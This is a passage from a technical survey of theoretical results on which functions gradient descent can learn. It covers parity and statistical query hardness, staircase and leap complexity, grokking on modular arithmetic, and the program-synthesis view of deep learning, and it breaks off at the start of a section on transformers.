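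This was the first proof that gradient descent can benefit from an extra nonlinear stage in this way, but that stage is a single clipped neuron, and the hidden layer stays fixed during training. The theorem also requires at least 12,000⁴ neurons, or about 2 × 10¹⁶, though Safran and Lee did not try to reduce the constants.

In July 2026, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved a result in which the hidden layers do learn. Their example for eight inputs, each 1 or −1, combines three levels:

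- x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

The target is a weighted sum in which every level contributes equally to the total variation. With 1,024 inputs, there are ten levels. The first layer tests all products of two inputs, about half a million, and keeps the 512 that correlate with the target. The next layer tests products of those 512, and so on, so training reaches the product of all 1,024 inputs without searching through the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible products. Networks of any fixed depth and polynomial width cannot come close to the target when the number of inputs is large, at least if they have smooth activation functions and moderate weights. The proof does not cover shallow ReLU networks.

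This fits with Malach and colleagues' theorems. The pairs alone account for a tenth of the variation, so a simple model can weakly approximate the target from them, and learning each level lets the network find the next. Unlike the usual training method, this one works on one layer at a time and prunes products that don't correlate with the target. It also depends on the target including the lower levels. If the target were only the product of all 1,024 inputs, which is a parity, no pair would correlate with it and pruning would leave nothing in the first layer.

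## From 2017: parity, which networks represent easily and gradient descent cannot find

The product of 1,024 inputs, on which Ren, Wang and Lee's training method would fail, is easy for a network to compute. If we write the bits as 0 and 1 instead of 1 and −1, this product becomes a parity function. Let s be the sum of n chosen bits. One hidden layer of n ReLU neurons gives 1 when s is odd and 0 when it is even:

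ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − … ± 2 ReLU(s − (n − 1))

For three bits, the formula has three terms:

| s | ReLU(s) | −2 ReLU(s − 1) | +2 ReLU(s − 2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 | 1 |

Each neuron after the first reverses the slope, so the output zigzags between 0 and 1 as s grows. For two bits, this is the exclusive-or network from the start of the report. To leave a bit out of the parity, we set the weights on that bit to 0. The same n neurons can then compute any of the 2ⁿ parities of n bits, so the network only has to learn which inputs to connect.

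### Forty examples are enough

The right algorithm can find the chosen bits quickly. Let vᵢ be 1 if bit i is one of the chosen bits and 0 if it isn't. Each example then gives an equation, in which we count modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0:

| Input | Parity | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | v₁ + v₂ = 1 |
| 011 | 1 | v₂ + v₃ = 1 |
| 111 | 0 | v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0 |

The first and third equations together give v₃ = 1. The second then gives v₂ = 0, and the first gives v₁ = 1, so the chosen bits are the first and the third. This method is called Gaussian elimination. With 30 bits, 40 random examples almost always determine the answer, and solving the equations takes tens of thousands of elementary steps.

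In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained a neural network on the same problem, using a random parity of d bits. The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons, several times more than it needs to represent any parity. Learning got harder as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

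### Learning from averages

Elimination works on individual examples, whereas full-batch gradient descent uses only averages over all of them. In the 1990s, Michael Kearns studied the limits of learning from averages. A statistical query learner chooses a function Φ of an input and its correct output, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of Φ over the whole distribution, with an error of up to τ. It can then choose another function, but it never has access to individual examples. To count as efficient, the number of queries and 1/τ must both be polynomial. Kearns proved that no efficient statistical query learner can find an unknown parity.

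The reason is that different parities are uncorrelated. If we again write inputs and outputs as 1 and −1, a parity is the product of its chosen inputs. For any two different parities, some bit belongs to one but not the other. Flipping that bit changes the sign of only one parity, and so changes the sign of their product. The inputs therefore form pairs whose products cancel, and the average product over all inputs is exactly zero. A learner that has correctly guessed 14 of 15 chosen bits thus finds no more correlation with the target than one that has guessed none.

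Choosing queries more cleverly hardly helps. Different parities are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular axes, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of a query's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most 1. If τ is 0.01, at most 10,000 parities can have a correlation above τ with the query, so an unhelpful answer rules out at most 10,000 of the roughly 10³⁰ candidates for 100-bit inputs.

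### The gradient's dependence on the target

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors applied the same reasoning directly to the gradient. Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the target parity, and ½(p(x) − h(x))² the loss. Let gⱼ(x) be the rate at which the output changes when weight j changes. The slope of the loss for weight j is then

average of p(x)gⱼ(x) − average of h(x)gⱼ(x)

The first average is the same for every target. Only the second, the correlation between h and gⱼ, carries any information about which parity we are looking for. By Pythagoras's theorem again, the squares of gⱼ's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most the average of gⱼ². For a randomly chosen parity, the expected square of the second average is therefore at most that number divided by 2ⁿ. Adding this up over all the weights gives

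expected squared signal ≤ G²/2ⁿ

where G² is the sum of the averages of gⱼ² over all weights.

For n = 30, 2ⁿ is about 1.07 billion, so the typical signal is at most about G/32,768. If we estimate the gradient from 1,000 examples, the random error is about G/32, roughly a thousand times larger than the signal. Reducing the error to the size of the signal would take about a billion examples, which is about the number of possible inputs. For n = 100, the signal is about 10⁻¹⁵ times G, far smaller than the rounding errors of 32-bit arithmetic.

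The bound holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights. Extra neurons or layers can help only by making G exponentially large. Otherwise, training follows almost the same path whichever parity produced the data, and the resulting network can match at most one parity.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) turned this into a theorem about complete training runs. It covers networks of polynomial size trained on gradients averaged over the whole distribution, with a little random noise added at every step. If n is large enough and neither the learning rate nor the gradients are exponentially large, gradient descent needs at least 2^(n/10) steps to raise its accuracy on a random parity above ½ + 2^(−n/10). The variance of the noise can be as small as 2^(−n/10). Rounding would remove noise that small from the labels, and Gaussian elimination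 would still work, so the failure is due to gradient descent and not to bad data.

The difficulty also depends on the parity being unknown. If we know in advance that all the bits count, we can build a suitable network, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can learn this case. Information about intermediate steps can also help, which matters for language models that write out their reasoning. In another of their experiments, each input was k small images of a line, and the target was the parity of the lines' directions. Once k was large enough, a network trained only on the final answer made no progress in 20,000 iterations. A network that was also given the direction of each line during training learned within 2,500.

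### Smooth inputs and ordinary targets

*Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) showed that the problem persists when the inputs are more natural than strings of random bits. The inputs can follow a Gaussian distribution, and the target can be any periodic function of one weighted sum, such as cos(2πv·x) with an unknown weight vector v. On a bounded region, a small network with one hidden layer can approximate such a function. But if v has a large magnitude and a random direction in a high-dimensional space, the gradient is again almost the same for every v.

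Shamir's simplest case shows what the loss looks like. Suppose the model is cos(2πw·x), which has exactly the right form, and only w has to be learned. With two inputs and v = (2, 2), the loss has a maximum at w = 0, minima at v and −v, and no other flat points. Both minima are perfect solutions, so there is no bad one to get stuck in. Yet the loss is very close to 1 almost everywhere else:

| Distance from w to v | Loss |
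|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | about 0.71 |
| 0.5 | about 0.993 |
| 1 | less than 1 by about 3 billionths |

In many dimensions, a random starting point is almost certain to lie on the plateau.

Restricting the target instead of the inputs is not enough either. Shamir studied targets computed by small networks that add up several ReLUs and clip the sum to between 0 and 1. Under a standard kind of complexity assumption, almost any fixed choice of weights gives a target that is hard to learn for some input distribution. A learner could succeed on a fixed target by ignoring the data and returning the right network, so the proof considers only learners whose predictions stay the same when we stretch or rotate all the inputs in the same way. Gradient descent has this property if we first rescale the data so that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, a common preparation step. Stretching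 can turn an easy set of weights into a hard one, so a learner unaffected by stretching must either learn both or fail on some input distribution. Shamir concludes that we need assumptions about the inputs and the target together to explain why training works in practice.

Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, used a similar idea to prove a bound for a function from number theory. The Möbius function is 0 for whole numbers divisible by the square of a prime. For the rest, it is 1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd, so its value is 1 for 6, −1 for 30 and 0 for 12. The network receives a number either as its remainders after division by many primes or as its digits in a prime base, with each remainder or digit represented by a point on a circle. A fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights has no preferred direction, so it must perform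 equally well on every rotated version of the target. Theorems from number theory imply that any single function has at most a tiny average correlation with those versions.

By the theorem, noisy gradient descent with polynomially many steps almost certainly does not do noticeably better than always answering 0, whatever the network's width and depth. Pozdnyakov lists possible ways around this, such as a different encoding of the numbers or a transformer that learns its own encoding, but expects them to fail too. In earlier experiments by David Lowry-Duda, transformers learned something about where the Möbius function is 0, but hardly anything about its sign elsewhere. The function is a less clean example than parity because it may be hard to represent as well as to learn. The usual way to compute it is to factor the number, and no small network for it is known.

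### SGD can imitate any efficient learner

These results don't prove that every form of gradient descent fails on parity. Abbe and Sandon's theorem, mentioned earlier, shows that single-example SGD can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm. That includes Gaussian elimination, which learns parities, so SGD can learn them too. The network needs only polynomial size and ends up almost as accurate as the original algorithm, even with a small amount of noise added to the weights at every step.

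The network's starting weights encode the learning algorithm as a circuit, and some of the weights serve as memory that SGD rewrites as examples arrive. The design is the same for every target parity, so it does not give away the answer. But a person must already know a good learning algorithm to build it, and the theorem does not show that random starting weights would also work. Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that there may be no practical reason to run an algorithm this way. Their point is that a proof that SGD fails has to assume something more about the network, the noise or the batches.

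Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out how this depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ. They assumed that the computer rounds each component of the gradient to a multiple of ρ, after limiting it to between −1 and 1. They proved two results:

- If bρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any learner that uses examples.
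- If bρ² is larger than a constant times the logarithm of (steps × weights), SGD can do no more than a statistical query learner, so it cannot learn parities efficiently.

The first result holds because a sufficiently precise average determines an exact count. Suppose the learner asks what fraction of a batch of 100 examples has a 1 in the first position. If the answer is 0.37 with an error below 0.005, exactly 37 examples do. The learner can then ask how many of those also have a 1 in the second position, and keep narrowing the batch this way until only one example fits, which recovers that example from averages alone. With an error of 0.05, the learner could not tell 37 from 40, and the method would fail.

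The two conditions are far apart. With ρ = 1/256, imitation works for batches of fewer than 32 examples. For 100,000 steps and 100,000 weights, the statistical query limit applies only above about 1.5 million examples, if we ignore the constant. Neither theorem covers a batch of 1,000 at that precision. The same imitation result holds for full-batch gradient descent on a fixed sample of m examples if ρ is below 1/(8m). Gradient descent therefore cannot learn parity from noisy or coarsely rounded averages, and apparently cannot learn it with ordinary networks, but it can with networks built to exploit exact arithmetic.

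### Parities of a few bits

The bound on the signal depends on the number of possible targets. If we know that only k of the n bits affect the answer, there are far fewer targets. With 30 bits, there are 27,405 for k = 4, compared with 155 million for k = 15. Statistical query learners then need on the order of nᵏ queries, which is polynomial for any fixed k. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested whether ordinary training comes close to that limit.

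The experiments used n = 10, 20 or 30 bits, with k = 2, 3 or 4 of them chosen, and trained each network on new random examples at every step. They covered 15 kinds of network, including ordinary ReLU networks of width 10, 100 and 1,000, with three loss functions, three ways of drawing the starting weights, and batches of between 1 and 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, as the theory predicts for a good statistical query learner. On larger problems, the exponent was larger. Small transformers and networks only just wide enough to represent the parity also succeeded, but they needed batches of at least 16.

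In most runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues found good evidence that this was not a random search, although it looks like one. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, yet none of a million runs finished unusually early. The length of a run depended mostly on the network's starting weights, and hardly on which examples were used to train it. Widening the network also stopped helping after a point, whereas more neurons would keep speeding up a random search.

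Their explanation begins with a single ReLU neuron whose incoming weights are all 1. This neuron cannot compute the parity, but its gradient shows which bits were chosen. The slope for weight i is, up to sign, the average of the target times xᵢ over the inputs for which the neuron is active. If bit i is one of the k chosen bits, multiplying by xᵢ cancels it and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, the result is a product of k + 1 bits. Whether the neuron is active depends on the majority of the bits, and the majority correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits. With 51 bits, four of them chosen, the slope is about 0.0011 for each chosen bit and 0.00007 for each of the rest. An average over ten million examples is accurate enough to show the difference at once. With small batches, each step is mostly noise, but the differences add up over many steps.

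This progress is visible in the weights long before it affects the error. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. It grew steadily throughout the plateau, and differently from how it grew in training on random labels. For a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums together, they proved why the error drops suddenly. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the relevant weights in the other sums, so growth is slow at first and then very fast. When k is at least 3 and n is large, gradient flow spends nearly all of its time with an error of 49% or more.

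Their proof for ordinary ReLU networks requires starting weights of exactly 1 or −1 and batches of order nᵏ examples, but in their experiments training often worked with a batch of one. They also found a case where deep networks with polynomial activation functions learned a parity almost perfectly, although training one layer at a time could not do better than guessing. So the failure of Ren, Wang and Lee's layer-by-layer method on a pure parity doesn't imply that training all layers together would fail, at least when the parity involves few bits.

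This becomes impractical as k grows. For ten bits out of 100, nᵏ is 10²⁰. Abbe and Sandon's theorem implies that full gradient descent with polynomial resources and some noise can learn random parities of k bits only if k stays fixed as n grows. Gaussian elimination works for any k, but a few wrong labels make it fail. Computer scientists believe that with even a little label noise, every algorithm needs a number of steps that grows like n raised to a power proportional to k, and several cryptographic schemes depend on this.

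### More neurons to find a parity than to hold it

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, asked how wide a network must be for the gradient to reveal a parity of k bits out of D. Once we know the bits, a number of neurons proportional to k is enough, however large D is. Finding them can take many more. The authors count only neurons that compute substantially different functions, so a thousand copies of one neuron count as one, and they call the result the effective width. If each measured slope has an error of up to τ, the effective width at the start must be about

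Dᵏ⁻¹τ²

ignoring constants and logarithms. Below that, the measured slopes can all be zero whichever parity is the target. The bound applies to learners whose first layer stays the same when every measured slope is zero. A construction in which each neuron watches a different group of inputs shows that this width is also nearly sufficient.

For three bits out of 100, D² is 10,000. With τ = 0.1, the network needs an effective width of about 100, and with τ = 0.01 a few neurons are enough. Averaging over N new examples gives an error of about 1/√N, so the number of examples times the effective width must be about 10,000. A learner can therefore make up for a narrow network with more data and time, or the reverse.

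This may help explain why Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir found that SGD converged faster on networks larger than the one that generated their data. The extra neurons may be useful for finding the solution even though the final network doesn't need them. However, the trade-off assumes an idealised learner. In Barak and colleagues' experiments with three bits out of 40, adding neurons eventually stopped reducing the number of steps, and Singh and colleagues also report that actual training differs from this ideal.

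### Hard targets without bad local minima

Training can be hard even without bad local minima, which are points where every small change raises the loss although better solutions exist elsewhere. People often blame such points when training fails, but Shamir's cosine example has none and is still hard. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, September 2026) proved something similar for a whole class of models that can compute parities.

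Their models are tree tensor networks, in which each node combines vectors from the nodes below it by a rule that is linear in each vector separately, as the product xy is linear in x and in y. If we write bits as 1 and −1, multiplying two of them gives their exclusive or, so a tree of products computes a parity. By Kearns's theorem, statistical query learners therefore cannot train these models efficiently on every target they can represent.

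Furman and colleagues nevertheless proved that, for every target the model can represent exactly, every local minimum that is also minimum-norm is a perfect solution. A setting of the weights is minimum-norm if no equivalent setting has a smaller sum of squares. For example, if a model multiplies two weights, then 4 × 1 and 2 × 2 give the same function, but the squares add up to 17 in the first case and 8 in the second, so the first is not minimum-norm. Without this condition, the guarantee is only that from any imperfect setting, some continuous path leads to a lower loss without ever going uphill. They checked their main theorems in Lean.

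A saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions lead downhill, can slow training down instead. For example, the loss ½(1 − w₁w₂…w₁₅)² has a saddle point where all 15 weights are zero. Raising them all together lowers the loss, so this is not a local minimum. But when every weight has reached 0.1, their product is only 10⁻¹⁵, and the loss has hardly changed. Furman and colleagues found a similar saddle for parity, at a point where the model has learned about half of the function. With n inputs, the loss near that point falls no faster than the distance from it raised to the power n/2. For 30 inputs, this is the 15th power, as in the example.

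They also proved that at every point with zero gradient that isn't a perfect solution, some of the model's internal vectors don't use all their dimensions, so the model is effectively smaller than its full size. This does not prove that actual training runs pass close to the flattest saddles. The proof that efficient training fails still comes from Kearns's theorem, and their claim that other hard targets have saddles like those of parity is only a conjecture. Ordinary neural networks can also have bad local minima, which these models lack only under the minimum-norm condition. The landscape theorem holds for both easy targets and parity, so the absence of bad local minima cannot explain why the easy targets are learnable.

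## From 2018: which targets gradient descent does learn

Researchers partly explained why training works by studying networks far wider than anyone would build. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that the wider a network is, the less its weights move during training, and that a wide enough network behaves like linear regression. This makes training easy to analyse, but the network's neurons no longer adapt to the data.

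### Wide networks that barely move

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of k neurons, with random starting weights of size about 1, and its output is divided by √k. The neurons' random contributions mostly cancel, so the output starts at around 1. Training can raise it by 1 by shifting every neuron about 1/√k in the helpful direction, because these shifts add up instead of cancelling. With a million neurons, each weight moves by about 0.001.

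Over such a short distance, the output is almost a linear function of the weights. Yang and Li (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials*, describe how theorists use this to replace the network with a simpler formula:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Δ₁g₁(x) + Δ₂g₂(x) + …

Here f₀ is the network at the start, Δⱼ is the change in weight j, and gⱼ(x) is the rate at which the starting network's output changes with that weight. The functions gⱼ are called the model's features. The random initial weights fix these features before training, and training only chooses the multipliers Δⱼ. The squared loss is therefore bowl-shaped, and with enough features its lowest point fits the sample perfectly.

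The price is that Barron's and Hsu's lower bounds for building blocks fixed in advance now apply to the network.

If the output is divided by k instead of √k, a shift of size δ in every neuron changes the output by only about δ, so the weights have to move a substantial distance, and the features change with them. The output weights can absorb either factor, so both networks can represent exactly the same functions and differ only in how training changes them.

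With fixed features, we can also predict the order in which a network learns. The error splits into components, each of which shrinks like e^(−λt) at its own rate λ. If λ is 1 for one component and 0.01 for another, then at time 5 less than 1% of the first remains, but 95% of the second. Yang and Li note that for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the components with the largest λ are low-degree polynomials. Nasim Rahaman and colleagues found a similar preference in a deep ReLU network in 2019. They trained it on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50, and it fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones had larger amplitudes. This is an example of an inductive bias, a training procedure's tendency to reach some of the functions that fit the data rather than others.

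### Learning three bits one at a time

To see what moving features add, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two targets. The inputs have d bits, written as 1 or −1, and only three of them matter, but the learner doesn't know which three:

- x₁x₂x₃
- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Eight ReLU neurons can represent either target, because 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ takes eight different values and a piecewise-linear function can pass through any eight points. With fixed features, either target requires on the order of d³ examples. When training also changes the features, SGD learns the sum from a number of examples proportional to d, but that is too few for it to learn the product alone.

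A simplified model of one neuron shows why. The model keeps only the neuron's three relevant weights, each starting at 1/√d, and training increases the neuron's correlation with the target. Apart from constants, that correlation is w₁w₂w₃ for the product and w₁ + w₁w₂ + w₁w₂w₃ for the sum.

For the sum, the slope for w₁ is about 1 from the start, so w₁ grows immediately. The slope for w₂ is roughly w₁, so w₂ grows next, and the slope for w₃ is w₁w₂, so w₃ grows last. All three reach 1 in less than 1.5 units of time, however large d is. For the product alone, each slope starts as the product of two tiny weights. The weights take 9 units of time to reach 1 when d = 100, 99 units when d = 10,000, and 999 when d is a million. In actual SGD, the noise from single examples also requires a smaller learning rate as d grows, so the number of steps grows even faster, roughly like d².

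Abbe and his co-authors call a target a merged staircase if we can put its products in an order where each adds at most one new variable. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ qualifies, but x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because x₃x₄ adds two new variables. They proved that a target with a fixed number of relevant bits must have this property for SGD to learn it from a number of examples proportional to d. The property is also sufficient, except for some unlucky choices of coefficients.

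### Leap complexity

The same three authors then asked how long the harder targets take to learn. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) defines the leap of a target as the largest number of new variables that any one of its products introduces, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the products introduce 1, 2 and 4 new variables, so the leap is 4.

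They conjecture that SGD with a new example at every step needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d steps if the leap is 1. Each step takes time proportional to d, so for a network of fixed size the total time is about d^leap, and at least d². The table ignores constants and logarithms and takes d = 100:

| Target | Leap | Examples with fixed features | Examples with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 100 million | 1 million |
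| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | 100 million | 100 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 100 million | 100 |

With fixed features, adding easier terms to the target doesn't help, because only the degree of the largest product matters. It does help with SGD, because learning the easier terms first helps the network learn the harder ones.

In one experiment, a network with 300 hidden neurons learned a target that depended on 14 of 100 input bits and was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The network's error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time it learned another product. The largest step added five new bits, so the target has a leap of 5, compared with 14 for the parity of the same 14 bits.

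The proof covers much less than the conjecture. It assumes Gaussian inputs, a smooth activation function, products that each contain the previous one, and training one layer at a time with the weights kept within limits. The conjecture assumes ordinary random starting weights, which rules out Abbe and Sandon's specially built networks. It also assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as d grows. Abbe and colleagues point out that if this number could grow, a target could have a leap of 1 and still contain a parity of very many bits, with separate terms revealing which bits matter. SGD would quickly find the relevant bits but might then be unable to fit the parity.

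The leap also depends on what the learner does with the outputs. As with parity, the target affects the average gradient only through correlations, at least with the squared loss and a new example at each step. For a standard Gaussian input z, the target y = z³ − 3z has a leap of 3, and the average of yz is zero. But if we cube the outputs first, the average of y³z is 324, so the learner can detect the dependence on z from this correlation.

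*The Generative Leap* (2025) builds this freedom into the definition. The learner may apply any function to the output, and that function may also use the relevant directions the learner has already found. The resulting number is never larger than the corresponding version of the ordinary leap, and in the example it falls from 3 to 1. Some targets that seem hard for SGD are therefore hard only for learners that use the raw outputs. Transforming the output doesn't help with parity, because parity's output is always 1 or −1, and any function of such an output is a multiple of it plus a constant.

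### Learned features on any inputs

The staircase results assume evenly distributed bits or Gaussian inputs. In 2026, Feldman and colleagues asked whether learned features could still beat fixed ones if the learner had to succeed on every input distribution. Barzilai proved that they can in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026).

The inputs consist of m blocks of m² bits. Each block has a rule that requires some of its bits to have particular values, such as "bit 1 is on and bit 7 is off", and the target is true when at least one rule holds. Training takes one gradient step on the hidden layer, using only the signs of the slopes, and then runs SGD on the output weights. During the hidden-layer step, noise in the neurons' constants makes some neurons active on only a few positive examples. After the step, such a neuron counts the bits in its block of a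 new input whose values match none of those examples. If the block's rule holds in all of those examples, any input that breaks the rule has a count of at least 1. A feature fixed in advance could not do this, because the count depends on which examples the network received.

The network's training time is at most exponential in about m^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, while any fixed set of features that can represent all these targets must be exponentially large in m. This settles Feldman and colleagues' question, but the network's time still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs, so these targets are not efficiently learnable in the usual sense. Because of the logarithmic factors, if we set all constants to 1 and allow a 10% error, the network's bound beats the one for fixed features only when m is in the hundreds of millions. The architecture also has separate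 neurons for each block, so the network does not have to learn where the blocks are.

### From memorising to trigonometry

Features can also combine into a complete algorithm. The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on some of the entries in the tables for such operations. The networks soon got every training entry right but did no better than guessing on the others. Much later, their accuracy on those other entries rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

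Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a network that adds modulo 113 and found the method it had learned. The network places each number a at the angle 2πka/113 on a circle, for a few whole numbers k, and combines the sines and cosines of two such angles with the usual identities for adding angles. It then scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This score is 1 when c is the correct answer and smaller otherwise. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. With k = 50, the same answer scores −0.94. Adding the scores for several values of k makes the correct answer stand out.

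A lookup table of the training pairs and the trigonometric method both fit the data, and the network can represent both, so universal approximation cannot explain why training moves from the first to the second. A good part of the reason is a penalty on large weights, which favours the more compact method.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that training produces this kind of structure in a much wider class of tasks. A group is a set of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the rotations and flips of a square. The network has to predict the result of any two operations in a row. Every finite group has a list of basic components, called irreducible representations, which we can use to build any description of the group by matrices. For modular addition, each of these is a wave of a single frequency.

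He and colleagues study one hidden layer with the activation function t², trained by gradient flow. From almost every random start, each neuron comes to use a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, if it has one). When the order of the operations doesn't matter, as in addition, the component that is strongest in a neuron at the start remains, and the others shrink exponentially fast. Different neurons end up with different components, and their combined outputs give the correct answer the highest score. The proof assumes that the network trains on the complete table, so it explains the form of the solution but not how a network trained on 30% of the pairs answers the rest correctly.

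### A network that learns almost everything it can represent

In *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (Kam, Cadet and colleagues, 2026), the question of what a network can represent nearly settles what it learns. The task is again arithmetic, this time modulo 97. Each number a becomes a point x on a circle in the complex plane, and b becomes a point y, so that multiplying the points adds the numbers. The activation function is zᵏ, a polynomial, which is exactly what the 1993 theorem excludes. With k = 2, each neuron computes

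(ux + vy)² = u²x² + 2uvxy + v²y²

The three products x², xy and y² stand for 2a, a + b and 2b. A network of any width can only combine these three, so it can represent a + b but not a + 2b. With products of k factors, a network can represent ma + nb, for small m and n, only if m + n = k, and it can never represent ab.

The experiments covered 39 tasks, five values of k and three random starts, or 585 runs in all. The outcome matched the prediction in 584 of them. That figure overstates the evidence about training, because in 510 runs the network could not represent the target, so no training procedure could have succeeded. Gradient descent succeeded in 74 of the other 75 runs. The remaining run also succeeded when given more steps and a limit on the size of the gradient.

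The successful networks generalised as soon as they fitted their training pairs. They could not memorise the pairs, because the output is a mixture of at most seven products, and more than 3,700 training pairs are enough to determine seven coefficients. An ordinary ReLU network with 256 hidden neurons memorised all 39 tasks. On the four tasks that the other network could never represent, such as ab, the ReLU network typically generalised 3,700 to 7,500 steps after fitting the training pairs.

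Kam and colleagues also made a ReLU network reduce its input to a few numbers before the hidden layer, and trained it on modular addition. With one or two numbers, it couldn't fit the training pairs. With four or eight, it memorised them but did not generalise within 50,000 steps, and with 16 or more it also generalised. One number is enough in principle, because it can carry the ordinary sum a + b, which has 193 possible values, and 193 ReLU neurons can turn each of them into the right answer. Kam and colleagues interpret the failures at the narrow end as a lack of capacity. If the hidden layer had 256 neurons, as in their main ReLU experiment, then even the narrowest network could represent the task, and training failed to find the weights.

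### Is deep learning a search for simple programs?

Furman (January 2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, suggests that modular addition is typical of what training does. The hypothesis is that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. A program here is any method built by combining small steps. The hypothesis is modeled on Solomonoff induction, an ideal learner that considers every program consistent with the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, and even approximating it takes exponential time.

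The most direct evidence comes from looking inside networks. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues traced how an image classifier, InceptionV1, recognises a car. Some neurons detect windows, wheels or car bodies, and a later neuron combines their outputs to detect these parts in the right arrangement. The network also uses many of the same simple detectors to recognise other objects, much as a program reuses subroutines.

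Other evidence is less direct. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that a network which generalises well on real photographs can also fit the same photographs with random labels. Its capacity is the same in both cases, so something about the data and the training must lead it to a good solution when one exists. Networks with different architectures also tend to arrive at similar internal representations. If real targets are compositional, that would explain why networks of practical size can represent them. All of this fits the hypothesis, but much of it would also fit any bias towards simple functions, including the preference for slow waves. Only the studies of networks' internal workings support the claim about programs in particular.

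Furman acknowledges that clean examples are very rare and come from small or unusually constrained networks, but suggests that researchers may be looking at the wrong level, as if they were trying to understand a video game by probing the chip's transistors. That is possible, but then failing to find a program in a network is not evidence against the hypothesis, which makes the hypothesis hard to test.

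A commenter on the post raised parity, which has a very short program that gradient descent fails to find on many bits. Furman agreed and added pseudorandom functions, which short programs compute but no efficient learner can recover from examples. So "simple" cannot just mean short. Another commenter argued that every network is already a program, and that the claim should be about simple functions instead. Furman answered that two settings of the weights can compute the same function and still behave differently under further training, because their gradients differ. For example, the network with the single number b outputs zero at both b = −1 and b = 0, but a small increase in b changes the output only when starting from b = 0. This is a good reason to look at more than the function, but nobody has yet defined which program a given set of weights contains.

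A commenter with a doctorate from a program synthesis lab asked what networks could be doing other than searching for fairly simple solutions made of parts. Without a precise definition of a program, the hypothesis might be true of almost any successful learner.

The largest gap is that nobody can explain why gradient descent's search is so fast. Solomonoff induction is impractical because there are so many programs to try, whereas gradient descent only searches close to its current weights. Furman tentatively suggests that simpler programs are often steps toward more complex ones, so training can build a solution piece by piece. Theorists have proved this for staircase targets, but they have no comparable result for photographs or language.

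## From 2019: transformers, what they can compute and what training finds

The networks in the previous sections take a list of numbers of fixed length. Language models have to handle texts of different lengths, and most of them use an architecture called the transformer. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. An attention layer computes three vectors from the vector at each position, called the query, the key and the value. For position i, the layer scores every position j by multiplying i's query and j's key entry by entry and adding up the results. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 3 and 0, for example, become about 0.95 and 0.05. Position i then receives the weighted average of all the values. After each attention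 layer, a small ReLU network processes each position separately, using the same network weights for every position.

### Any sequence function, and any algorithm

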